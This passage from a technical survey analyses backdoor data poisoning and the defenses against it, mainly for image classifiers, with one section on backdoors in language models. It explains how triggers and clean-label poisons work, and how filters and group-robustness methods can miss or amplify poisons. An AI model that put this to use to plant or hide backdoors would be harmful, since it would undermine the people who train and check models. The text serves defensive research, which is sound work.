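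In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the data contained 2,500 poisons. Each random half contained about 1,250, and adding more had no effect on the output, so the trigger's strength was close to zero although the attack was very effective. The estimated strengths ranked a random poison above a random clean image only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99%. They could see the problem because they knew which images were poisons, but a defender who doesn't know would have to try several fractions of the data.

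The experiments also used CIFAR-10, which has no rare classes, so few legitimate features rivaled the trigger in strength. In a long-tailed dataset such as iNaturalist, hundreds of species might be at the steep part of their curves. Even a training set without poisons has a strongest feature, and deleting a fixed 10% of the training set would remove examples of that feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply that if some other feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defense would have no reason to prefer one over the other. That is persuasive for hats and antlers, but not for otterhounds. Strength measures how much training on examples with a feature helps the model on other examples with it, not whether adding the feature to another picture overrides everything else in that picture. A small sticker can't give a beagle the appearance of an otterhound,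 so that appearance can be a very strong feature and still be useless to an attacker.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a trigger precisely and ask what a learner must be capable of for a dirty-label attack to work.

In this setting, the learner sorts inputs into two classes using a classifier chosen from a fixed set, one of which, *h*\*, is always right. The attacker may change an input with a patch only if the patch doesn't change the true label, so that *h*\*(patch(*x*)) = *h*\*(*x*) for natural inputs. The attacker applies the patch to examples of one class, labels them as the other, and adds them to the training set. The learner then picks a classifier that fits all the training data.

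Whether this works depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of extra rules a classifier can hold without making mistakes on ordinary data. Formally, it is the largest *k* for which there are *k* separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning a label to each set, some available classifier gives every set its assigned label and still agrees with *h*\* on natural inputs with probability 1.

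In a small linear example, each input consists of three numbers (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>). Natural inputs lie in the plane *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0, with *x*<sub>1</sub> between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1. The true label is the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub>. The learner can choose any weights for the three numbers, and it predicts the sign of their weighted sum. The trigger changes *x*<sub>3</sub> to 1, which doesn't affect the true label.

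| Input | True rule: *x*<sub>1</sub> | Rule with a backdoor: *x*<sub>1</sub> + 10*x*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 2, 0), natural | −3 → negative | −3 → negative |
| (4, 1, 0), natural | 4 → positive | 4 → positive |
| (−3, 2, 1), with the trigger | −3 → negative | 7 → positive |

The two rules give the same output on every natural input. When the trigger is present, the second rule always outputs "positive", because even the lowest possible score is −5 + 10 = 5. The classifier can therefore give triggered negative inputs either label without changing its output on any natural input, so the memorization capacity is at least 1. More generally, the capacity for linear classifiers is at least *d* − *s* when inputs have *d* dimensions and the natural ones occupy only *s* of them.

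Clean data cannot determine the weight on *x*<sub>3</sub>, because *x*<sub>3</sub> never varies in them, so poisoned examples can set it. When the space has many more dimensions than the data use, the attacker does not need to know which dimensions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction will then usually work as a trigger, provided the natural inputs keep some distance from the decision boundary.

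Their two main theorems concern the sets of inputs that allowed patches can produce. If the capacity for such sets is at least 1, an attack exists. The number of poisoned examples that is enough to guarantee its success depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples. In language models, the count is likewise nearly constant as the clean data grows, although the VC dimension of a large network is far too big for the theorem to predict a number like 250.

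If the capacity is 0, no attack can meet their conditions. The proof has two cases. If triggered inputs sometimes occur naturally, a backdoored classifier makes mistakes on natural data, so the attack is not hidden. If they never do, that classifier is itself an example of a free extra rule, so the capacity is not 0.

Linear classifiers have a capacity of 0 when the data fill a solid convex region instead of a plane, ignoring points exactly on the dividing boundary. Suppose *x*<sub>3</sub> also varied naturally between −5 and 5. The input (3, 0, −1) has a positive true label, but the backdoored rule would score it 3 − 10 = −7.

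Data that fill the input space do not protect more flexible classifiers. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and classifiers that can switch between the two labels more often than the true rule requires. Such a classifier can use its spare switches to change the answer at isolated points, each with probability 0. If *d* switches are available and *s* are needed, its capacity to memorize such points is at least half of *d* − *s*, rounded down.

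### Filtering and robust learning

Most defenses try to find and delete the poisoned examples. A learner might instead keep all the data and still produce a classifier that no allowed patch can fool. Manoj and Blum prove that these two problems are nearly equivalent.

In one direction, a defender who can delete nearly all the poisons and few clean examples can train a robust classifier on what remains. This training minimizes the error under the worst allowed patch, so the classifier learns to ignore patches. In the other direction, a method for learning robustly from poisoned data also gives a filter:

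1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Let each classifier label the other half, and delete every example where its answer differs from the label in the data.

A robust classifier ignores the trigger and usually gives a poisoned example its true label, which contradicts the attacker's label, so the third step deletes most of the poisoned examples. The equivalence is only "near" because the two proofs tolerate different amounts of poison, up to a third of the data in the first direction and a sixth in the second. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed, and the amount of computation is comparable only when the worst-case error can be minimized efficiently. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* concludes that, under these conditions, every robust learner filters the data at least indirectly.

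This filter puts the long tail at risk. Its third step deletes each clean example that a model trained on other data gets wrong, and those are most likely to be examples with high memorization scores. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it limits only how many clean examples the filter deletes. If the robust classifiers have a 5% error rate, the limit is 10% of the training set, so a defender could stay within it and still lose most of the rare valid examples.

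### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

Memorization capacity, as Manoj and Blum use the term, concerns sets of inputs that have probability 0 under the natural distribution, such as points outside the plane. They contrast this with the long-tail theory, since a rare valid example has a low probability but still belongs to the natural distribution. So although Feldman's theorem and Manoj and Blum's both use the word "memorization", together they don't imply that fitting the long tail is what makes a model vulnerable.

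In the linear case, the true rule gives the right answer for every natural input, however rare, and puts no weight on *x*<sub>3</sub>, so fitting rare examples does not require the freedom that the attacker exploits. When the data fill a solid region, linear classifiers can still fit every rare natural input but have no capacity for a backdoor.

The ability to memorize rare examples can nevertheless come with the ability to learn a backdoor. In Feldman's simplified setting, the learner has to be able to give any label to any subpopulation, because nothing else in the data reveals the right label. If one possible subpopulation consists of triggered inputs that never occur naturally, the learner can also give them the attacker's label. Real image networks probably fall between this setting and the linear case, because they use patterns shared by many images but also have a lot of spare capacity.

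A further difficulty is that a finite training set cannot show whether an unusual input has a probability of 0 or one in a million. Manoj and Blum's theorems use the exact distribution, which no learner has, so they leave open whether some way of training a large network could remove its capacity for backdoors while preserving its ability to fit rare legitimate examples.

### Who knows the true labels

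Manoj and Blum's definition formalizes the earlier criterion that a trigger changes the model's answer but not the correct one. Like that criterion, it relies on the correct answers, here given by *h*\*, and a learner that already had *h*\* would not need to train.

The same gap affects Manoj and Blum's method for detecting an attack. The learner looks for a classifier that is right on every training example under every allowed patch. In the linear case, the classifier must label (−3, 2, 1) negative, because that point is a patched version of the clean example (−3, 2, 0), but a poison at the same point is labeled positive. No classifier can satisfy both, so the error stays high, which indicates that something is wrong. When Manoj and Blum tried a version of this on handwritten digits, the training error under the worst small change rose with the share of poisons.

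This works only if the learner is told which patches leave the true label unchanged, as Manoj and Blum assume. Suppose that *x*<sub>3</sub> records whether a beetle has a white mark on its wing case. If the mark identifies a species, *x*<sub>1</sub> + 10*x*<sub>3</sub> may be the correct rule, and a learner that treats the mark as one of these patches will not learn it.

People have some of the necessary knowledge. They can safely assume that a faint change to the pixels, or a tiny square in the corner, does not turn a frog into an airplane. But they would need an expert to tell them whether a mark on a beetle makes it a different kind of beetle.

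Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a defender who has the missing information, in the form of inputs correctly marked as containing the trigger or not. Kaneko proves that if the trigger condition enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data, a defender with equally many marked inputs can learn it by running the same training procedure as the victim. The attacker therefore cannot plant a condition that is too complicated for this defender to reconstruct, so the trigger cannot work like a digital signature, which is easy to verify but hard to forge.

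In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem does not help a defender detect a backdoor, and it assumes the marked inputs are already available. Kaneko suggests that these inputs could come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from investigating an attack that has already happened.

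## What difficulty scores can and cannot show

A defender who has no inputs marked as triggered can still track how quickly the model learns each training example. Some examples reach a low loss within a few passes through the data, while others take far longer. Many defenses rank the training set by a difficulty score, which is any measure of how hard an example is to learn, and treat one end of the ranking as suspicious. Some look for poisons among the examples the model learns first, and others among those it learns last.

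### Four difficulty scores

The simplest difficulty score is the loss on the example's training label. This loss changes during training, so an example with a high loss after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) may have a loss near zero after 50. Another score, time to learn, is the number of epochs until the model predicts the example's training label. A third score counts forgetting events, in which the model predicts the training label after one epoch and a different label after the next. Examples with many forgetting events count as hard.

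Curvature measures how the loss behaves around an example. If a network recognizes an image by a broad pattern, tiny changes to the pixels hardly affect the loss or its slope. If it has fitted the image individually, its decision boundary may bend tightly around that one point, and the slope changes quickly. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, estimate this as

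Curv(*x*) = (1/*nT*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x* + *hv*<sub>*i*</sub>) − ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*)‖².

Here *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the loss after epoch *t*, and ∇<sub>*x*</sub> is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and *h* is a small number such as 0.001. The formula nudges every pixel up or down, measures how much the gradient changes, and averages over *n* patterns and *T* epochs. (The curvature of the loss around the weights is a separate quantity.)

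This score takes only one training run, whereas Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models to compute their memorization scores. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 means they are proportional. These values are less impressive than they sound, because two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Unrelated scores as lopsided as these would have a lower similarity, but it would still be above zero.

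The test with wrong labels is easier to interpret. Garg and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 1% of CIFAR-10 and checked whether those images had high curvature. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabeled image scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one. Curvature's AUROC was 97.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, it was 90.9%, and it fell to 84.3% when 10% of the labels were wrong.

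High curvature doesn't show why an image is hard. The images with the highest curvature scores included rare valid examples, mislabeled images and pictures that fit two classes, such as a photograph of a wine glass beside a corkscrew. In one ImageNet run, 45 of the top 100 belonged to pairs of identical pictures with different labels. Garg and colleagues recommend using the score alongside other checks.

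### Poisons that a model learns first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known defense that treats easy examples as suspicious. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for stronger attacks. Linking a trigger to one class is simpler than learning what dogs and ships look like, so the network learns it sooner.

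Their defense works as follows:

1. Early in training, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), take a step that pushes the loss back up. Clean examples then hover near 0.5, while poisons tend to fall below it anyway because the network learns them so quickly.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the rest of training, lower the loss on the other 99% while raising it on the examples set aside.

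The defense does not need to find every poisoned example, because they all share a trigger and usually a target class. Unlearning the link between trigger and class on a few hundred of them can break it for the rest. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the training set was enough even when half of it was poisoned.

A defender can't just delete every example that has a low loss after about five epochs. The loss curves are averages, so some poisons still have a high loss at that point, and those may be enough for the backdoor to work, since some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. If the defender waits longer than about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss.

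### Poisons that look like outliers

Turner and colleagues, who introduced the label-consistent attack described earlier, also tested the opposite approach on ordinary dirty-label poisons. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then computed its loss on a training set of 50,000 images that included 100 poisons. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisons. A random 300 would contain fewer than one on average, so the poisons were clearly harder than average.

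This does not contradict the results of Li and colleagues, because the two teams measured loss with different models. A classifier trained only on trusted images has never learned the trigger, so it has a high loss on a frog image with a white square and the label "airplane", as it would on any mislabeled frog. A network trained on the poisoned images can use the square to predict "airplane", so its loss on the same image is low.

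That explains only part of the disagreement, since poisons can be hard even for the network that trains on them. Wu and colleagues tracked the training of networks on CIFAR-10 under three attacks at different poisoning rates and trigger strengths. For a pattern blended over the whole image and for a faint wave pattern, the loss generally fell faster on poisons than on clean images, and the difference grew with more poisons or a stronger trigger. How often the network forgot poisons depended more visibly on the attack. With few poisons or a faint blended pattern, it forgot poisons more often than clean images. It forgot them less often only when both the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were high enough.

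A difference in gradients may explain this. Wu and colleagues found that poisons produce larger gradients than clean images on average, and that these gradients are more aligned with one another because they all push the model toward the same class. Each poison therefore has a strong effect on the weights. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only 50 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, and their combined effect is too weak to dominate training.

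The standard patch attack was an exception. In some of Wu and colleagues' runs, the loss fell more slowly on its poisons than on clean images, although the attack eventually succeeded at a high rate. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images during training and can cut off or move a small patch. Turner and colleagues have evidence for this explanation. Augmentation made their attack nearly useless when the pattern was in one corner, but strengthened it when the pattern was in all four.

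Li and colleagues trained without augmentation, which may also explain why their models learned the same kind of patch quickly. They argue that any successful attack needs a trigger that is easy to learn. If "easy" means "learned early", the patch attacks that succeeded despite being learned slowly are a counterexample.

Whether Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates poisoned or clean images can depend on the poisoning rate. When Wu and colleagues ran it against a label-consistent attack, the 500 images it isolated were all poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10%, but all clean at 5%. So at 5% the defense unlearned 500 easy, legitimate images and left the backdoor in place.

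The 10% case is also unusual. This attack puts the trigger only on images of the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up exactly 10% of the data. When 10% of the data is poisoned, every training image of the target class carries the trigger, so the trigger perfectly predicts the label. At 5%, half of the class has no trigger, so the network must still learn to recognize the objects.

### Hard without the trigger, easy with it

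The label-consistent attack shows most clearly that the same example can be hard or easy depending on whether the trigger is present. Turner and colleagues altered 300 images of cars to make them difficult to classify, added the trigger and tracked their loss during training. The loss on these images was about the same as on clean images, and often much lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying almost entirely on the trigger and had learned little about the cars.

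A poisoned image works when its content, without the trigger, would not lead the model to the attacker's label. Clean-label attackers therefore make their images hard to recognize, and larger alterations gave higher attack success rates. But when Turner and colleagues added random noise to the images instead, a little noise helped and a lot made the attack fail. They suggest that when an image contains almost no useful features, the model can classify it with even a weak link between trigger and label. Such a link then fails on ordinary test images, where the trigger has to outweigh clear features of another class.

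In a dirty-label attack, the image contradicts its label, so the best images to poison are those whose true class the model easily recognizes. Wu and colleagues compared ways of choosing these images and found that, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the images a clean model was most uncertain about generally made worse poisons than randomly chosen ones.

The gap between the loss with and without the trigger would be a much better score than either loss alone, because a rare valid example has no small removable part that makes it easy. But a defender can compute this gap only after finding the trigger.

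### Rare groups and poisons in the same set

None of these experiments includes a labeled group of rare valid examples. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2024) uses two datasets that do. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds, which a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can classify most of the images by background alone. The rarest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the data, or about 57 images. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, which a model must classify as blond or not blond. Blond men make up 0.9% of the data.

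Ordinary training often gives poor worst-group accuracy on such data. Just Train Twice is a method for improving it when nobody has recorded which group each image belongs to:

1. Train a first model under restrictions that leave it with only the broad patterns.
2. Flag every training example that this model gets wrong.
3. Repeat the flagged examples many times (100 times for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA) and train a second model on the result.

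GEORGE, another such method, clusters the images in each class by how similar a network's internal representations of them are. It then gives more weight to the small clusters.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues added three kinds of poison. The backdoor attack put a 25 × 25 pixel white square on 1% of the images and gave those images a wrong label. The second was a subpopulation attack with 2% poisons, and the third was meant to change the model's answer on five chosen images. They then measured the share of each group that the two methods flagged.

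| Method, dataset and attack | Poisons | Rarest group | Second-rarest group | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, chosen images | 100.0% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | – | 9.8% |
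| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | – | 12.5% |

The flag catches nearly all the poisons and nearly all of the rarest group, so it cannot separate them. In the first row, it also flags 5% of the common groups. That is about 225 images, compared with roughly 47 poisons and 54 waterbirds on land, so more than half of the flagged images are common ones.

Some of the overlap comes from how the team built the poisons. The backdoor poisons on Waterbirds were landbirds on land labeled "waterbird". They had the same background and label as the rarest group, waterbirds on land, so a model that relies on backgrounds would get both wrong for the same reason. For the attack on chosen images, the team made the poisons from waterbirds on land, so the flag could hardly have distinguished them from that group.

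The first model's training was also heavily restricted. On Waterbirds, its penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong as in the team's later tests of a poisoning defense, and its learning rate was a thousandth as high. On CelebA, its training stopped after one epoch. A model restricted this much misses most patterns that depend on a few examples, whether those patterns are backdoors or legitimate.

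### What happens when a method repeats the poisons

Just Train Twice repeats the flagged poisons many times in the second round of training. To measure the effect, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared the usual procedure with an idealized one in which they removed the poisons from the flagged set by hand. The poisons stayed in the training data, but the method no longer repeated or favored them.

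| Method, dataset and attack | Attack success, usual procedure | Attack success, poisons not amplified | Worst-group accuracy, usual procedure | Worst-group accuracy, poisons not amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 31.4% | 0.8% | 61.6% | 82.3% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, chosen images | 20.0% | 13.3% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
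| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

For the subpopulation attack, success means the relative loss of accuracy on the target group. On CelebA, a method designed to improve accuracy on blond men made a previously ineffective backdoor work almost every time. The result for chosen images is much weaker evidence because, with five images and three runs, the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is one success out of 15 attempts.

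Repetition raises the poisons on Waterbirds from 1% of the training images to about 11%, based on the shares in the earlier table. But more repetition does not always help the attacker. Attack success was 66.6% when the method repeated flagged images 20 times and 20.4% when it repeated them 100 times. The results also varied a lot between runs, especially with 2% poisons. Amplification still strengthened the attack in nearly every variation tested, including a larger network and an attacker who knew nothing about the groups.

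In the column without amplification, the backdoor succeeded only 0.3% of the time, even though the CelebA training data contained about 1,600 triggered faces. These poisons were hard examples because the attack was failing under this kind of training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the poisons were easy examples and the attacks worked. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues accept that a defense aimed at easy examples would probably not harm minority groups in the same way, but argue that realistic attackers can insert only a few poisons, which will not be easy to learn.

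### A theorem about loss

The same team presents what they call an impossibility result for methods that use loss to find minority groups. The result concerns a setting with two classes, where each poison is a copy of a legitimate image with the opposite label.

Suppose a model gives the right label an average probability of 0.90 on the group it finds easiest. The two class probabilities add up to 1, so flipped copies of that group average only 0.10 for their labels. The team assumes that no set of flipped copies averages higher than the easiest legitimate group. A legitimate group averaging below 0.10 would violate this assumption, because its flipped copies would average above 0.90. The poisons, which are flipped copies of the easiest group, are therefore at least as hard on average as every legitimate group.

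The theorem extends this from averages to individual examples. Let *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> be the average probability on a legitimate group and *μ*<sub>*p*</sub> the average on the poisons. Assume that the probabilities in both sets have the same standard deviation *σ*, and that one draws the examples independently. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

*σ* ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (*μ*<sub>*c*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*p*</sub>)/2,

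then a random poison has a higher loss than a random legitimate example with probability greater than 1 − ε.

This condition is strict. If the average probability is 0.30 for the rarest group and 0.10 for the poisons, a guarantee of 90% requires a standard deviation of at most 0.023, so nearly every waterbird on land would need a probability close to 0.30. In practice, a hard group is likely to contain some images the model gets right and others it gets badly wrong. Because of this, equal spread is also doubtful, as the probabilities in an easy group tend to bunch together.

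A bigger problem is that the poisons have no trigger. The two probabilities add up to 1 only because the poison and the original are the same picture. Adding a white square to the poison makes the pictures different, and a network that has learned the square can give the original its true label and the poisoned copy the attacker's label. The theorem therefore applies to flipped labels and to triggers the model has not learned, but not to a working backdoor.

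Where the theorem applies, loss separates poisons from legitimate examples well, because the probability in the theorem's conclusion is the AUROC for telling them apart by loss. The theorem also shows that a method that amplifies every example above some loss threshold will amplify the poisons first. A defender who knew that the assumptions held could discard the poisons by setting a higher threshold, while keeping most of the rare group.

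### When a defense removes the rare group

EPIc, a defense that treats hard examples as suspicious, repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients resemble those of few others. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that it eventually removed almost all the poisons and removed the rarest group at a similar rate. It removed far fewer images from the common groups.

To measure the harm from dropping images of under-represented groups, the researchers compared EPIc as designed with a version that kept every such image. Both versions remove poisons, so the difference in worst-group accuracy comes from losing those images.

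| Data and attack | Worst-group accuracy, minority images protected | Worst-group accuracy, EPIc as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% | 55.3% |
| Waterbirds, chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| CelebA, random 10%, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| CelebA, random 20%, backdoor | 52.3% | 43.1% |
| CelebA, random 50%, backdoor | 50.3% | 46.4% |
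| CelebA, all images, backdoor | 45.9% | 43.6% |

The largest drop is from 54.8% to 40.5%. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal it, since it was 94.0% without protection and 93.9% with it. The backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time either way, so removing the blond men didn't improve security.

But the gap shrinks steadily as the dataset grows, from 14.3 points to 2.3. On the full dataset it is smaller than the variation between runs, as is the gap for the backdoor attack on Waterbirds. Most of the narrowing comes from a decline in the protected version. Some of it may also come from the number of blond men, which rises from only about 150 in the 10% sample to about 1,500 in the full dataset. That may be enough for a model to learn the group even after heavy deletion. The evidence that EPIc removes rare examples is strong, but how much harm this does depends a lot on the data.

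The team found larger losses in federated learning, where many users train copies of a model on their own data and send back the weight changes. Defenses that trim or average away unusual changes lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 to 55 points and overall accuracy by at most 19. The team also tried STRIP, which disturbs each input to a trained model and looks for predictions that stay suspiciously confident. They tested it on a model trained with Just Train Twice, whose strong restrictions leave it unsure about most inputs, and no cutoff caught the triggered images without also catching clean ones.

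A final experiment combined the two approaches, using EPIc to pick out probable poisons so that Just Train Twice would not repeat them. Getting attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. When the poisons were identified perfectly, the same pipeline kept worst-group accuracy above 80%. Both methods single out hard examples, so one adds little that could correct the other's mistakes.

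### Combining scores

Combining scores is useful only if they carry different information. Adding more measures of difficulty may not help much, because they tend to agree. For instance, *APEX* measures how much random noise inside a trained network makes its prediction for an example unstable. It needs only one model, but it closely follows the memorization score, so it also puts rare valid examples and wrong labels at the same end of the scale.

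Following an example throughout training gives more information than looking at it at any one moment. *APEX* cites earlier work in which mislabeled and atypical examples showed different learning dynamics. In the corrupted-label experiments described earlier, networks first predicted the true label for most mislabeled examples and memorized the wrong label only later. An unusual ladybug has few similar examples in the data, so the network is less likely to settle on one wrong answer before it learns the right one.

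Several newer defenses use changes over training to improve on Anti-Backdoor Learning. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes one that repeatedly revises its division of the data into clean and poisoned pools, and another that isolates poisons in stages to reduce false alarms. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a network on all the data, keeps the half with the lowest loss, and makes the network unlearn the other half. This strengthens the backdoor and weakens everything else, so poisons make up a larger share of the examples with the lowest loss. After further rounds, the method uses the strongly backdoored network as a reference for picking poisons out of the full dataset. It is well suited to separating strong poisons from easy clean images, but it assumes that poisons are easy, so it is less useful against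 weak ones.

Features that never depended on the suspect labels provide a different kind of information. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack that changes labels but leaves every training image untouched. The attacker first trains a model on conventional poisons, then searches for label changes on clean images that push a new model along the same training path. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made the new model classify 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the attacker's target class.

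One test for a bad label is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbors that have a different label. Which neighbors are nearest depends on the network used to represent the images. For an attack that labels dogs as cats, the test had an AUROC of 54.6% with the poisoned network's own representation, barely better than guessing. The AUROC was 96.7% with DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen these labels, and 99.5% with a network that had the poisoned network's architecture but was trained on correct labels. The poisoned network's representation worked badly because fitting the false labels had moved the dogs toward the cats.

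Put together, these results suggest the following profiles. They are an inference from separate experiments, and real examples will vary.

| Kind of example | Loss early in training | Loss late in training | Label compared with similar images, using independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Fairly low | Low | Agrees |
| Dirty-label poison, many copies and a clear trigger | Very low | Very low | Conflicts |
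| Dirty-label poison, few copies or a faint trigger | High | High or low | Conflicts |
| Mislabeled by accident | High | Low once memorized | Conflicts |
| Rare valid | High | Low once memorized | Uncertain |

A very low loss early in training and a label that conflicts with similar images are together strong evidence of a dirty-label poison, but neither is enough alone. Weak poisons and accidental labeling mistakes are hard to tell apart, but a defender can usually delete both without losing anything useful. Clean-label poisons are harder to identify because their labels are correct, and any conflict with similar images depends on how the attacker altered the picture.

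For rare valid examples, the result depends on the last column. If the independent network represents an upturned ladybug close to other ladybugs of its species, the label agrees with its neighbors and the image is safe. If the network has seen few such pictures, the nearest neighbors may belong to other species, and the image looks mislabeled. The combination works best for examples that are rare only in the defender's own data.

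Dey and Islam's experiments show how many clean images a defense can delete. Their best audit with independent features compares each image with the average of every class. Against an attack meant to get trucks classified as deer, it deleted 6% of the training set, about 3,000 images, of which at most 1,500 could have been poisons. SPECTRE, an older defense that uses the poisoned network's representation, deleted 20% and left the retrained model with lower clean accuracy and a higher attack success rate. CIFAR-10 has no rare classes, so these figures don't show what either deletion would do to a long tail.

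A better ranking did not always produce a safer model. Dey and Islam tried four attacks, and in two of them Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a higher AUROC than their audit. But in the attack on dogs and cats, the model retrained after Confident Learning's deletions had 2.6 times the attack success rate of the model retrained after the audit's deletions.

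## What influence scores can and cannot show

An influence score estimates how much a training example changes the model's output on a given input. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, influence scores can help find the training examples responsible. A difficulty score can mark an example as unusual, but it doesn't connect the example to any particular prediction. Retraining, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, would measure an example's effect directly, but most influence methods use gradients from a single training run instead.

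### Influence functions

Influence functions are an old statistical tool that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the derivation. Suppose that the trained weights minimize the average loss over *n* examples. If one example *z* counts for slightly less, the minimum moves a little, and calculus gives the direction and size of the move. Leaving *z* out lowers its weight in the average by 1/*n*, so the loss on a test input *x* changes by about

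(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*x*)<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

The two ∇ terms are the gradients of the loss on *x* and on *z* with respect to the weights. *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the estimate in directions of sharp curvature, where the other examples keep the weights from moving far. In a model with one weight and 100 training examples, if the gradients are 2 and 3 and the Hessian is 4, leaving out *z* would raise the loss on *x* by about 2 × 3 / (4 × 100) = 0.015.

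The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl, and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a deep network. Its loss is flat or curves downward in some directions, so the inverse of *H* either doesn't exist or doesn't have the intended meaning. The usual remedy is to use an approximation of *H* that has no downward curvature and add a small constant, called damping. *H* also has an entry for every pair of weights, about 120 trillion for ResNet-18, so practical methods only approximate its inverse.

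In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) used a network small enough to compute the inverse exactly. They trained it on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones, then trained it again from different random starting weights. The correlation between the two sets of influence scores was 0.02, and small changes in damping also changed the scores a lot. Scores from actually retraining without each example were hardly more consistent, with a correlation of 0.04. Leaving out one digit in 1,000 probably changes so little that the randomness of training hides the effect.

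Influence estimates are better for larger changes to the data. Zhu and Cangelosi used influence functions to predict the outputs of models trained on random halves of four image datasets. The rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs was between 0.43 and 0.50.

### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead of analyzing its end point. It credits each training example with the drop in test loss that occurs when the model takes a step on that example. The common version approximates this from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Up to a constant factor, it is

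TracIn(*z*, *x*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *η*<sub>*t*</sub> ∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*) · ∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*),

where *η*<sub>*t*</sub> is the step size at checkpoint *t* and *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the loss there. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on *z* also lowers it on *x*, and the product is positive.

TracIn needs neither a Hessian nor a model trained to a minimum, and it is more stable. In K and Søgaard's test, its scores from two runs correlated at 0.78, although the top tenth of the rankings overlapped by only 56%. But TracIn does not estimate how the model would turn out if it were trained without the example *z*. Removing *z* would change the starting weights for every later training step, and other examples might have the same effect as *z*.

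TracIn and influence functions can therefore disagree even without any approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of influence in a simple classifier for which they could compute accurate reference values. The ranking based on the inverse Hessian was almost uncorrelated with the ranking based on a single training step.

### Why self-influence misses poisons

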